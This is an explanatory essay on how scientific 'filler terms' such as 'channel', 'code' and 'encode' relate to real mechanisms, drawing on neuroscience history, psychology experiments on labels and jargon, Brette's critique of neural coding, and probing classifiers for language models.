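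The same recordings contradicted part of the physical explanation of m³h. If three independent molecules hold a site open, it closes when any one of them leaves. When the voltage returns to rest, m³ therefore shrinks three times as fast as m, and the sodium current should fade three times as fast as the current from the moving molecules. The measured ratio was rarely above 1.2, so the moving parts are not independent. Inactivation also turned out to depend on activation, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley had given it a separate particle with its own response to voltage.

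Many researchers thought that only a recording of the current through a single channel would settle the matter. *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2025) recounts that Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann reported such recordings in 1976. They pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog muscle fibre to isolate a tiny patch of membrane, and saw the current jump between fixed levels a few trillionths of an ampere apart, as it would through a pore that is either open or shut. These channels open in response to the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, unlike the voltage-controlled ones in the squid. Later recordings from single sodium channels gave conductances close to those that other researchers had already estimated from random fluctuations in nerve currents.

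In 1984 Shosaku Numa's group worked out the sequence of the sodium channel in the electric eel. The channel is a chain of more than 1,800 amino acids that folds into four similar domains, each with a segment that carries four to seven positive charges. These segments move outward when the voltage rises. Hodgkin and Huxley had pictured negative charges moving inward, which would produce a current in the same direction, so electrical measurements alone could not have distinguished the two. From the late 1990s, X-ray images of crystallized channels showed the pore.

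The potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, which matches the exponent in Hodgkin and Huxley's n⁴. Catacuzzeno and colleagues call the match a remarkable prediction. Craver calls such matches fortuitous, and Hodgkin and Huxley's own remark favours his view, since they said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted their data better.

### How an owl tells left from right

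"The owl localizes the sound" describes a task without explaining how the owl does it. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism that uses the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. Suppose an owl's ears are 6 centimetres apart and sound travels at 340 metres per second. A sound from directly to the right travels 6 centimetres farther to reach the left ear, which takes 0.06 ÷ 340 seconds, or about 176 microseconds (millionths of a second). If the sound comes from 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, the extra distance is half as long and the delay is about 88 microseconds, less than a tenth of the time a single action potential can last.

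Carr and MacLeod (2010), in *Microseconds Matter*, explain that Jeffress needed only two kinds of part. Delay lines are nerve fibres of different lengths, so signals take longer to reach some places than others. Coincidence detectors are neurons that fire most when signals from both ears arrive together. A row might have five detectors, numbered from left to right, with the fibre from the left ear entering at neuron 1 and the one from the right ear at neuron 5. If a signal takes 44 microseconds to travel between neighbouring neurons, the arrival times in microseconds for the sound at 30 degrees to the right, counted from when it reaches the right ear, are as follows.

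| Neuron | Signal from left ear | Signal from right ear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 176 | 88 |
| 2 | 132 | 132 | 0 |
| 3 | 176 | 88 | 88 |
| 4 | 220 | 44 | 176 |
| 5 | 264 | 0 | 264 |

Neuron 2 fires most. Neuron 3 would fire most for a sound from straight ahead, and neuron 1 for a sound from directly to the right. The row turns a difference in time into a position, which other parts of the brain can use.

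Physiologists can replace much of the filler term "detects coincidences" with a description of the mechanism. In the neurons that Carr and MacLeod describe, signals from the two ears arrive on different branches of the cell. A small rise in voltage opens potassium channels, which let charge leak out again, so a signal from one ear fades before it can combine with a late signal from the other. By then, other explanations could rely on the word "channel".

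Anatomists later found delay lines in the owl's brainstem, though they differ somewhat from the ones Jeffress drew. *Resolution of interaural time differences in the avian sound localization circuit* (Fischer and Seidl, 2014) describes a bird circuit in which the signal from the nearer ear reaches the whole row of neurons at about the same time, and only the fibre from the opposite ear supplies graded delays. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have understood this tissue from recordings and stains alone, without a theory of what it had to compute. That is hard to prove, but Jeffress had at least told anatomists what to look for.

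His circuit does not seem to work for gerbils, whose heads are so small that the greatest natural delay is about 150 microseconds. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* reports that neurons in gerbils and guinea pigs respond to a broad range of delays, and that most respond best to delays at the edge of the natural range or beyond it. A row of such neurons would make a poor map. These animals may instead compare the total activity on the two sides of the brain. For example, if the neurons on each side fire 50 times a second for a sound straight ahead, moving the sound to the right might raise the left side to 70 and lower the right side to 30. The difference of 40 would indicate how far the sound had moved.

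Krakauer and colleagues present this as a discovery that gerbils use a different algorithm from owls. Carr and MacLeod more cautiously wrote that gerbils "might" use one. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a 2025 review, describes the source of the internal delays in mammals as still under debate. The two methods also don't divide neatly between birds and mammals. Fischer and Seidl simulated bird neurons and found that a Jeffress map could not distinguish delays within a chicken's natural range for sounds below about 500 hertz. At those frequencies, a neuron's firing rate hardly changes near its peak, and only the steeper parts of its response carry enough information. "Localizes sound" is true of all these animals, but it would have been a mistake to infer the gerbil's mechanism from the owl's.

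### Coding in DNA

Craver's example of a harmless filler term was "coding" in DNA. When a gene codes for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, the cell first copies the gene into a strand of messenger RNA, a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. A molecular machine called a ribosome holds the strand while small molecules called transfer RNAs drift in. Each transfer RNA has three letters at one end that pair with a particular triplet, or codon, on the strand, and carries a particular amino acid at the other end. When the letters pair, the ribosome joins the amino acid to the growing protein and moves along the strand by three letters. There are 4³ = 64 codons, of which 61 specify amino acids and three end the protein chain.

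Biologists can use the genetic code to predict how a change in a gene will change a protein. The codon GAG puts glutamic acid into the protein and GUG puts in valine, so changing GAG to GUG should replace glutamic acid with valine. People with sickle-cell disease have this change in a haemoglobin gene, and their haemoglobin has valine in place of glutamic acid at that position.

Biologists used "code" before they could give any of this detail, and some of their early guesses were wrong. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed a code in which neighbouring triplets overlap. Each letter would then belong to as many as three triplets, so changing one letter could alter up to three amino acids in a row, but the sickle-cell mutation alters only one. Francis Crick suggested in 1955 that the cell must contain small adaptor molecules to bring each amino acid to the right letters, and within a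 few years biochemists had found transfer RNA. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of the letter U to a bacterial extract and got a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. The result suggested that UUU, the first codon to be translated, stands for phenylalanine.

### Mirror neurons and the word "understand"

Researchers studying nerves, hearing and genes said openly what they did not know, and they proposed explanations that could be proved wrong. A carrier of the kind Hodgkin and Huxley first imagined would have produced an outward current. An overlapping genetic code would have restricted which amino acids could be neighbours. A Jeffress map in a gerbil would need neurons sharply tuned to delays that gerbils actually encounter. Researchers tested each of these predictions, found that it failed, and rejected the explanation behind it.

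The claim that mirror neurons "understand" other people's actions has a weaker history. Researchers first found these neurons in a part of the monkey's brain that prepares movements. The neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees one. The usual argument, as Krakauer and colleagues reconstruct it, is that an experimenter can tell from the neurons' activity what the monkey intends when it acts, and that the same activity appears when it watches someone else with the same intention, so the monkey has understood the other individual's intention.

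Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments did not separately test whether the monkey understood anything, and that researchers mistook an interpretation for a result. The recordings would look much the same if the monkey were preparing to copy the movement, or if it had merely learned to associate seeing a grasp with making one. Using the word "understand" hides the fact that nobody has determined which of these explanations is right. They add that, as far as patients' understanding of actions has been tested, the results do not support the theory.

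They also object to saying that a neuron understands, because they think only a whole animal can understand. Figdor, who allows that neurons might literally decide, would probably disagree. The complaint about the missing experiment holds whether or not a neuron can understand.

In one such experiment, a monkey could watch a person reach toward one of two boxes, sometimes for food and sometimes just to move the box aside, and then choose a box. If it picked the right one only when the person had been reaching for food, it would have shown some understanding of what the person was doing. The researchers could then silence the mirror neurons and repeat the test. If the monkey still chose correctly, it would not have needed those neurons to understand the reach, and researchers would have to find out what else the neurons do when they fire.

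## Why a label feels like an explanation

Molière's examiners applauded an answer that contained almost no information. People in experiments do something similar when they rate a circular explanation more highly because it includes a name for the behaviour being explained. Psychologists have a fair idea why this happens, but they know less about whether the name also stops people from asking further questions, which would be a more serious fault in a filler term.

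### The man who took the painting

In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) had 160 American adults each read one of four short stories about odd behaviour. In one, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that he did it because he has a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. Others read that he did it because he has Depathapy, a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. The researchers had made up the word. Participants rated how satisfying the explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.40 without the made-up word and 4.40 with it, which is slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4.

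The name might have worked by making the tendency sound like a recognized condition, so in a second experiment, with another 160 people, both versions called it "a condition". People were still more satisfied with the explanation that included the name (4.39 against 3.58). For a third experiment, Giffin and colleagues changed one more phrase, replacing "is defined by" with "causes", so that the condition was said to cause the tendency. This time the name made no significant difference. Among people who saw no name, those who read "causes" were more satisfied than those who had read "is defined by" in the second experiment.

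Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads people to infer a hidden cause of the behaviour. In their first experiment, people who saw the name agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause (4.21 against 3.73). In the third, the name added nothing when the explanation already used the verb "cause", which is itself on Craver's list of filler terms. The reaction to the name is less foolish than it looks, because the claim that something in Randy produces his behaviour would carry a little information if it were true, as would the claim that opium has a power to cause sleep. But the participants' only evidence for the claim about Randy was an invented word.

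Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but the effect was about half as large, accounting for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in ratings compared with 7 per cent in the original. People who saw the name also blamed the character less, as in the first American experiment, but they were no more likely to believe in a common cause. That counts against Giffin and colleagues' account, though a single question about a cause shared by "all and only" such people is a crude measure of what people assume.

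Another 133 students read the stories and answered the questions a week later. Of the 68 who had seen the word "depathapy", only 5 mentioned it when they wrote down what they remembered. Yet 72 per cent of those 68 described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25 per cent of those who had seen no name. Aslanov and colleagues suggest that the name reminds people of diseases, and that they then apply what they know about diseases in general. This is compatible with the first account, because most people know that diseases have causes.

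The title of the Russian article also says that the label's influence persists after people forget the label. This held for blame and for how people expected others with the tendency to behave. The effect on satisfaction was not significant a week later, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the effect had disappeared.

### Labels that other people already use

A widely used label seems to explain more than a newly coined one. Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Explaining without Information*, call widely used labels "entrenched". They report four experiments in which people preferred explanations that used entrenched labels, even when the label only named the thing to be explained. In two of the experiments, most participants could not report that entrenchment had affected their judgment.

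In *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020) tested the same idea on medical diagnoses. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one of them replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some participants read that mental health experts already accept this name, and others read that the two colleagues had come up with it themselves. Both groups read that nothing else is known about perreptophobia. People who believed the name was in common use thought the reply answered the question better.

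The next experiment made the label even less informative by telling participants that a patient's symptoms occurred together by accident and had no common cause. Participants accepted this when asked, but those who thought the label was in common use were still more inclined to believe in a common cause.

Mental health professionals generally gave uninformative labels low ratings, but they preferred the ones in common use. The evidence for this preference is fairly weak (p = 0.039), and the preference vanished when the order of the questions drew attention to the difference between the labels. Laypeople kept the preference even then. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) reports a similar effect among American partisans, who rated a circular explanation as more informative if some political community used its label than if none did.

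Hemmatian and Sloman think people rely on how commonly a label is used because it is often a good guide. A patient who learns that he has shingles can look the word up and find out how long the rash will last. The habit misleads him only when there is nothing to look up. It may extend from names of disorders to the verbs scientists use, though participants in these experiments didn't rate such verbs. If so, "encode" would seem more explanatory than a verb a neuroscientist had just made up, because thousands of papers already use it.

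### Irrelevant neuroscience and invented jargon

Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2008. One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was only that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The researchers also wrote a version of each which added that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This addition does not help explain the curse, but it raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It did not raise them among 48 experts, who thought it made good explanations worse.

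*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts to repeat the result. In the first, which ran over more than a decade of lectures, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
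|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The brain scans hardly helped the bad explanation and seem to have harmed the good one. These students read the explanations during a lecture on good scientific practice, which may have made them more skeptical. In the second study, 430 people rated explanations of 18 phenomena online. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less scientific training, much as in 2008. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople.

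The related claim that pictures of brains are persuasive has held up less well. According to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (2017), two reviews and several further studies failed to replicate it.

Newer experiments suggest that jargon can make circular explanations more satisfying. For *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off light when someone crushes it. The plain circular answer was that crushing candy can result in visible light, and another version added that "charged leptons collide". Across three such questions, adding jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing ordinary words with jargon raised it by 0.40, even though people found those answers harder to understand.

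When an explanation described each step between cause and effect, replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered readers' satisfaction by 0.39 points. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore asked people how many gaps an explanation had. Readers saw fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon than in plain ones, apparently because they assumed that the unfamiliar words filled the gaps. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers cannot have been learning anything from the words' meanings. These results support Craver's complaint that a filler term can hide a gap that a question mark would have left visible.

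Cruz and Lombrozo speculate that language models could learn to add jargon, because their training data may reflect the cues people rely on when reading explanations. They did not test explanations written by models.

### Trying to explain a zipper

Jargon lost much of its appeal when people had to explain something themselves. In one of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, 512 people rated how satisfying circular explanations were, wrote explanations of their own, and then rated the originals again. Ratings fell by 0.42 points for the explanations that contained jargon and rose slightly for the plain ones.

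*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a similar method that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. They reported understanding less after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

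One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. The person wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a student who can say what the visual system is for and which inputs it responds to may believe that "it processes images" describes how it works.

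Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also made people less confident that they understood unrelated ones. The attempt seems to remind people how little they can explain in general.

Experts have the illusion too, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) describe how Isaac Newton worked out in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was most likely. His calculation was right, but the reason he gave in words would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Woodward's idea is that an explanation should help people answer questions about changed conditions, and Newton's explanation failed to do this.

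### Do labels stop inquiry?

Yudkowsky, who proposed the rule based on the game Taboo, argued in 2007 that some words work as "semantic stopsigns". Someone asks what caused the universe and hears the answer "God". The obvious next question is what caused God, but a person for whom the word is a stopsign does not think of asking it. His political example is a speaker who offers "liberal democracy" as the solution to a problem without considering how it would solve it. For Yudkowsky, whether a word is a stopsign depends on whether a particular person stops asking questions when they reach it, just as Craver's judgment of a filler term depends on whether its users have forgotten that it was provisional.

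The argument is plausible, but a high satisfaction rating is not evidence for it, because someone can be satisfied with an answer and still want to know more. In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) found that people tended to be more curious after answers they found more satisfying. In their first study, 184 adults read answers from a children's reference book to questions such as why some stars explode. They rated how satisfying each answer was and how curious they were about several follow-up questions. When an answer was rated one standard deviation more satisfying, curiosity was about 0.22 standard deviations higher. In a second study, 396 people read explanations from textbooks, and the figure was 0.32 for related questions and 0.17 for unrelated ones. Some people may give higher ratings than others in general, which would help explain the association for unrelated questions.

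A defender of the stopsign argument could reply that it concerns the original question, not the follow-ups. People in the second study did become less curious about the original question after reading the answer, by about half a standard deviation, but there was no evidence that curiosity fell further in those who were more satisfied. A better reply is that all the answers came from books and contained real explanations. "Randy has depathapy" may not suggest new questions the way "Massive stars collapse at the end of their lives" does. Liquin and Lombrozo also measured curiosity by asking people about it, without observing what they went on to read.

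In one experiment that Liquin and Lombrozo cite, children were less likely to ask for more information after a mechanistic explanation than after a circular one. The stopsign argument might lead one to expect the opposite. But this result concerns circular answers in general. Adults notice the gap in a plain circular answer and tend to miss it when the answer contains jargon, so a label might stop questions that a plain circular answer would not.

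To find out, researchers would have to give people the same circular answer with and without a label, then let them choose whether to read more about it. None of these experiments did that, and the accounts of why labels satisfy people are consistent with either result. Someone who infers that Randy's behaviour has a hidden cause might want to know what it is, or might assume that doctors already know. Cruz and Lombrozo have some evidence for the first possibility. People who had read jargon were more inclined to say they would consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, though they might not actually do so.

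There is less evidence about scientists. Weisberg and colleagues tested 48 neuroscience experts, and the online study by Väth and colleagues included 84 people with a doctorate or a more senior position in neuroscience or a related field. The participants judged other people's explanations in a few minutes, and nobody checked what they investigated afterwards. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest in an essay, without testing it, that a satisfying explanation may lead some scientists not to look deeper. Their example is believing that one understands how memories form because one knows the anatomy of the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming them. They add that stopping at an incomplete theory is natural when the theory is useful. Hille and Armstrong, at least, kept investigating after they had the word "channel".

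## What it means to say that neurons encode something

As a runner speeds up, the cells that set her heart's rhythm fire more often, so someone who recorded those cells could estimate her speed. Hardly anyone would say that the cells encode her speed, but neuroscientists often have the same kind of evidence when they say that a brain cell encodes the position of a sound or the tilt of a line.

The heart example comes up in a dispute that started when the neuroscientist Romain Brette argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that talk of neural coding is often misleading. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, defined a neural code as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity. They rejected the heart example because it did not come from a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette replied in *Neural coding* (2019) that their definition gives no reason to exclude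 it.

People use "encode" for at least three claims. The weakest is that a neuron's activity depends statistically on something else, so the neuron tends to fire differently when that thing changes. A stronger claim is that an observer can decode the thing from the activity, meaning that the observer guesses better with the recording than without it. Researchers who train probes on artificial networks test a claim of this sort. The strongest is that the rest of the brain uses the activity as a code for the thing. The first two claims are true of the runner's heart cells, but "encode" sounds wrong for them because nobody supposes that her brain uses her pulse to work out how fast she is running.

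### How much a spike tells an observer

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948, provides a way to measure statistical dependence. Mutual information is the amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If S is the stimulus and R is the neuron's response, then

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

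where H(S) is the uncertainty about the stimulus before anyone looks at the neuron, and H(S | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. To calculate an uncertainty, multiply each possibility's probability p by −log₂ p and add the results.

Suppose a neuron fires on 90 per cent of trials with stimulus A and on 10 per cent of trials with stimulus B, and an experimenter shows A and B equally often. At the start, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the neuron fires, the probability that the stimulus was A is 0.9, and if it stays silent, the probability that it was B is 0.9. In both cases the remaining uncertainty is

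−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A neuron that always fired for A and never for B would score 1 bit, and one that fired equally often for both would score 0.

We can't infer causes from this number, because mutual information is symmetrical. The stimulus carries the same 0.53 bits about the neuron that the neuron carries about the stimulus. The number also depends on the experiment. If the experimenter shows A on only 10 trials out of 100, the neuron fires on 9 of those and on 9 of the 90 trials with B. A spike used to indicate that the stimulus was probably A, but now it is equally likely to have come from either stimulus. The mutual information falls to about 0.21 bits, although the neuron has not changed.

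Decoding can fail here even though the statistical dependence remains. An observer who ignored the neuron and always guessed B would be right on 90 trials. One who watched the neuron could guess B on the 82 silent trials and be right on 81, but would be right on only 9 of the other 18, for a total of 90. The observer can use the recording to tell which guesses are less certain, but not to guess correctly more often.

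### Why the retina "encodes" dogs

Now suppose a second neuron gets all its input from the first. It fires on 90 per cent of the trials in which the first neuron fires and on 10 per cent of those in which the first is silent. It therefore fires with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 when the stimulus is A, and 0.18 when it is B. If A and B are again equally common, the second neuron carries about 0.32 bits about the stimulus, compared with 0.53 for the first.

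This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If a later stage R₂ depends on the stimulus only through an earlier stage R₁, then

I(S; R₂) ≤ I(S; R₁)

Because the later stage gets all its information about the stimulus from the earlier one, observing both stages reveals no more about the stimulus than observing the earlier one alone. Observing both also reveals at least as much as observing the later one alone. The later stage therefore carries at most as much information about the stimulus as the earlier one. If a stage has several inputs, the limit is the information they carry together.

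When someone looks at a photograph of a dog, what the brain learns about the photograph comes through the retinas. Retinal activity must therefore carry at least as much information about whether the photograph shows a dog as activity in any later visual area. In the statistical sense, the retina encodes "dog", and so does the sensor in a camera. Encoding in this sense cannot explain how people recognize dogs, because a person with healthy eyes and damage to later visual areas may fail to recognize the dog even though the retinas carry as much information about it as before.

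Later stages can still make information easier to use without adding any. Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random, and each of two cells responds to a different lamp. Either cell alone carries 0 bits about whether the lamps match, since its own lamp is as likely to match the other as not, but the two cells together carry the full 1 bit. If a third cell fires only when exactly one of the first two does, it carries that bit by itself. A muscle driven by the third cell could therefore act on whether the lamps match, which a muscle driven by just one of the first two could not do. An explanation of recognition has to describe how the brain makes changes of this kind, and measurements of mutual information do not reveal that.

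Brette and his critics disagree partly because they use "information" in different senses. Brette wrote that perceptual systems must "build information" from the relations between what an animal senses and what it does. Schultz and Gava objected that information cannot be built, presumably because of the data processing inequality. Brette answered that he meant knowledge, which an organism builds up much as scientists do, and that the inequality is irrelevant to it. He is right that an organism can learn to use signals it could not use before. But however much it has learned, the inequality still limits how much information its neurons can carry about a particular stimulus.

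### Brette's case against the codebook

Brette accepts that neural activity correlates with stimuli in experiments. He gives three reasons for denying that this correlation supports the claim that the brain reads a code.

People who decode a stimulus from spikes rely on facts about the experiment that they could not learn from the spikes. If a runner on a treadmill has a pulse of 150, the person who set up the treadmill may be able to work out her speed. Outside the laboratory, the same pulse could come from climbing stairs or being frightened. Brette points to neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, whose responses to a stimulus change with the task an animal is doing. The experimenter knows the task but could not work it out from a count of one neuron's spikes.

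Brette also argues that the brain lacks the experimenter's codebook. Experimenters compile the codebook by presenting known stimuli and recording the spikes that follow. A brain cannot do this, because it has access to the stimulus only through its senses. Many sensory neurons make the problem worse by adapting, which means that they fire less and less while a stimulus stays the same. Suppose a bright light makes a neuron fire 50 times a second at first and 20 times a second after a minute, while a dim light makes it fire 20 times a second at first. A rate of 20 could then mean a dim light that has just come on or a bright one that has been on for a minute. Some researchers describe adaptation as a way to transmit more information. Brette replies that it does so only for someone who knows how the code has changed, as the experimenter does but the organism does not.

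Two other commentators, Mirski and Bickhard, whom Brette quotes with approval, argue that the missing codebook leads to a regress, because reading a code requires an interpreter who already knows both the signals and what they stand for. A theory of the mind was supposed to explain that knowledge, but the theorist has instead assumed a little man in the head who already has it.

Brette's remaining premise is that a correlation alone is not a step in a causal explanation. Experimenters often use a firing rate as the code, but a rate is a count of spikes over time, and neurons respond to individual spikes as they arrive. He compares the usual picture of the brain to a bureaucracy in which one clerk looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and leaves it for another clerk, who reads it later and fills in another form. This picture omits the timing that real behaviour depends on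 and leaves unclear what the first clerk should write when the image contains no lines.

His strongest example comes from hearing. Humans and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds to the left or right mostly by comparing their loudness at the two ears. In a part of the brainstem called the lateral superior olive, physiologists found neurons whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with the difference in loudness. For several decades, the accepted view was that these neurons encode the difference by subtracting one ear's signal from the other's. A few researchers noticed that the neurons also respond to the difference in arrival times and to the overall loudness, but most kept the accepted view. In 2018, Franken and colleagues reported that experimenters had been recording from local neurons and mistaking them for the principal neurons, which send signals on to other areas. The experimenters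 had missed the principal neurons because these fire only briefly to a sound from one side.

An observer could decode the loudness difference from the neurons in the older recordings. The further claim that other areas got it from these neurons turned out to be wrong. Brette says that the coding story prolonged the mistake. That is harder to establish, because people can record from the wrong cells under any theory, and it took better recordings to correct them. But the episode shows that researchers can be right about the first two senses of "encode" and wrong about the third.

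From all this, Brette concludes that the coding metaphor "cannot provide a valid basis for theories of brain function".

### Gears and parking spaces

*Codes, Functions, and Causes* (Barack and Jaegle, 2019) replies only to the causal part of Brette's argument. Barack and Jaegle read him as claiming that only whole organisms have functions, and that causes and effects in the brain form loops, whereas coding implies a one-way sequence from input to encoder to decoder to output.

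Barack and Jaegle respond to the first claim by pointing out that biologists routinely assign functions to organs. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if the goals these functions serve belong to the animal. Researchers can likewise break a psychological capacity down into ever simpler functions, as Dennett recommended for getting rid of inner agents. Barack and Jaegle think coding suits this approach well because Shannon defined encoding and decoding in terms of probabilities, without assuming that anybody understands the message. They grant that someone still has to determine what the message is about.

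They are right about functions, and their answer also weakens Mirski and Bickhard's worry about a regress. If the "reader" of a neuron's activity is a simpler mechanism than the animal, we don't need to posit a little man who interprets that activity.

Barack and Jaegle argue that even when causes form a loop, each pair of elements in it can stand in a linear relation. They add that one variable can encode another just by carrying information about it in Shannon's sense, even where no algorithm is involved. This second argument defends only the statistical sense of "encode", which Brette had already accepted and which the runner's heart cells also satisfy. Barack and Jaegle also note that artificial networks that work in discrete steps can imitate continuous behaviour such as handwriting and speech. In Craver's terms, these networks are how-possibly models, which show that a chain of steps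 can produce the behaviour but leave open whether brains work that way.

Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two of them would turn together if the third were absent. With all three in place, none can move, because if the first turned clockwise, the second would have to turn anticlockwise and the third would have to turn both ways at once. Brette argues that someone who studies the gears two at a time will not discover why the system is stuck.

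The example supports him less than he thinks. Anyone who knows that touching gears turn in opposite directions, and knows which gears touch, can work out that the three are stuck. The rule about pairs and the arrangement of the gears together explain why. Barack and Jaegle can accept this, because a mechanistic explanation has to both take a system apart and describe how its parts fit together.

Brette has a better example in his reply to another commentator, Gulli, who thought Brette had merely exposed the familiar confusion of correlation with causation and offered a checklist of tests for telling them apart. An office has ten parking spaces and twelve employees who drive. The boss always arrives early and finds a space, so he tells the people who complain to get up earlier. The records support him, and so would an experiment, since any one employee who came earlier would find a space.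 But if all twelve came earlier, two would still have nowhere to park. The boss's causal claim is true of each employee, other things being equal, but he still does not understand how the car park works. Similarly, an experimenter who changes one neuron's firing and sees a change in behaviour has gone beyond correlation but may still not understand how the circuit works.

### A codebook without a reader

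Another commentary, by de-Wit and colleagues, accepts much of the criticism. As Brette describes it, they agree that researchers focus too much on what an experimenter can decode, and they want researchers to ask what the brain might be able to decode. Brette replies that "decode" is still a metaphor. A literal decoder turns a signal back into the message's original form, as a telegraph operator turns clicks into letters, but the brain does not turn spikes back into lights and sounds.

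This reply seems too strict. The genetic code, which the commentator Merker cites as a proper use of the word, has no reader in Brette's sense either. A cell turns messenger RNA into protein, a different material from the message, and has no table of codons to consult. The transfer RNAs together serve as a codebook, although no part of the cell knows what a codon stands for. The connections between neurons, shaped by evolution and learning, might serve the same function in a brain.

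The premise about the codebook is therefore true if it means that the brain has no copy of the experimenter's table, but something in the brain might still be able to use the signal. Brette's request for evidence is a stronger argument. He says that anyone who claims adaptation improves a code would have to show that the organism precisely compensates for the changes. In the example of the two lights, another neuron might signal how long the light had been on, and a circuit that received both signals could tell a bright light that had been on for a while from a dim one that had just come on. Finding that circuit would answer Brette's objection in that case, but until someone finds it, "encode" is a placeholder for whatever the circuit does.

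The premise about context needs a similar limit. It holds for the spike count of a single neuron, which many coding claims are about. Whether it holds for the whole brain depends on whether other neurons carry the missing context. Two commentators, Lehky and Sereno, suggested looking at large populations of neurons and the relations between their responses. Brette objects that it is the observer who notices those relations. He is right that something must act on a population's activity, just as it must on a single neuron's, but a population can carry context that one neuron leaves out.

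The premise that a correlation is not a step in a causal explanation holds up best, and none of these critics refutes it. But it does not support Brette's general conclusion, because researchers can sometimes supply the missing steps. In an owl's brainstem, for example, they can trace how signals from the two ears meet at a neuron and make it fire. In such cases, "encode" is short for a process they could describe in full.

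Brette allows talk of coding at the edge of the nervous system. Cells in the eye have to turn light into electrical currents, and the optic nerve is a bottleneck for the eye's signals. It makes sense to ask how much noise such a channel adds, or how much of what it carries is redundant, and Horace Barlow asked such questions in 1961. Brette doubts that the same approach works for a category such as "tree", which the mind may construct rather than receive from the world. An experimenter can still calculate how much information a neuron carries about trees, but only after deciding which photographs count as pictures of trees.

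## Probes and the claim that a network encodes a concept

Researchers who study whether an artificial network encodes a property must decide what counts as an example of it, such as which photographs count as pictures of trees. They start with inputs that people have labelled, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well, they often report that the network encodes the property.

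### From an accuracy score to "encodes"

Researchers often probe for part of speech. They take sentences in which people have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. They run the sentences through a trained language model without changing its weights, and record the vector of activations that one layer produces for each word. They train the probe on these vectors and tags, then count how often it gives the right tag in sentences that were not used in training.

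The simplest probe is linear. It has a direction and a constant for each tag, and it scores a tag by measuring the word's vector along that direction and adding the constant. It then picks the tag with the highest score. Suppose a layer of two units produces vectors near (3, 1) for nouns and near (1, 3) for verbs. If the noun direction is (1, 0), the verb direction is (0, 1) and both constants are zero, a word with the vector (3, 1) scores 3 as a noun and 1 as a verb. Training adjusts the directions and constants until the probe makes as few mistakes as possible. A more powerful probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer between the vector and the scores.

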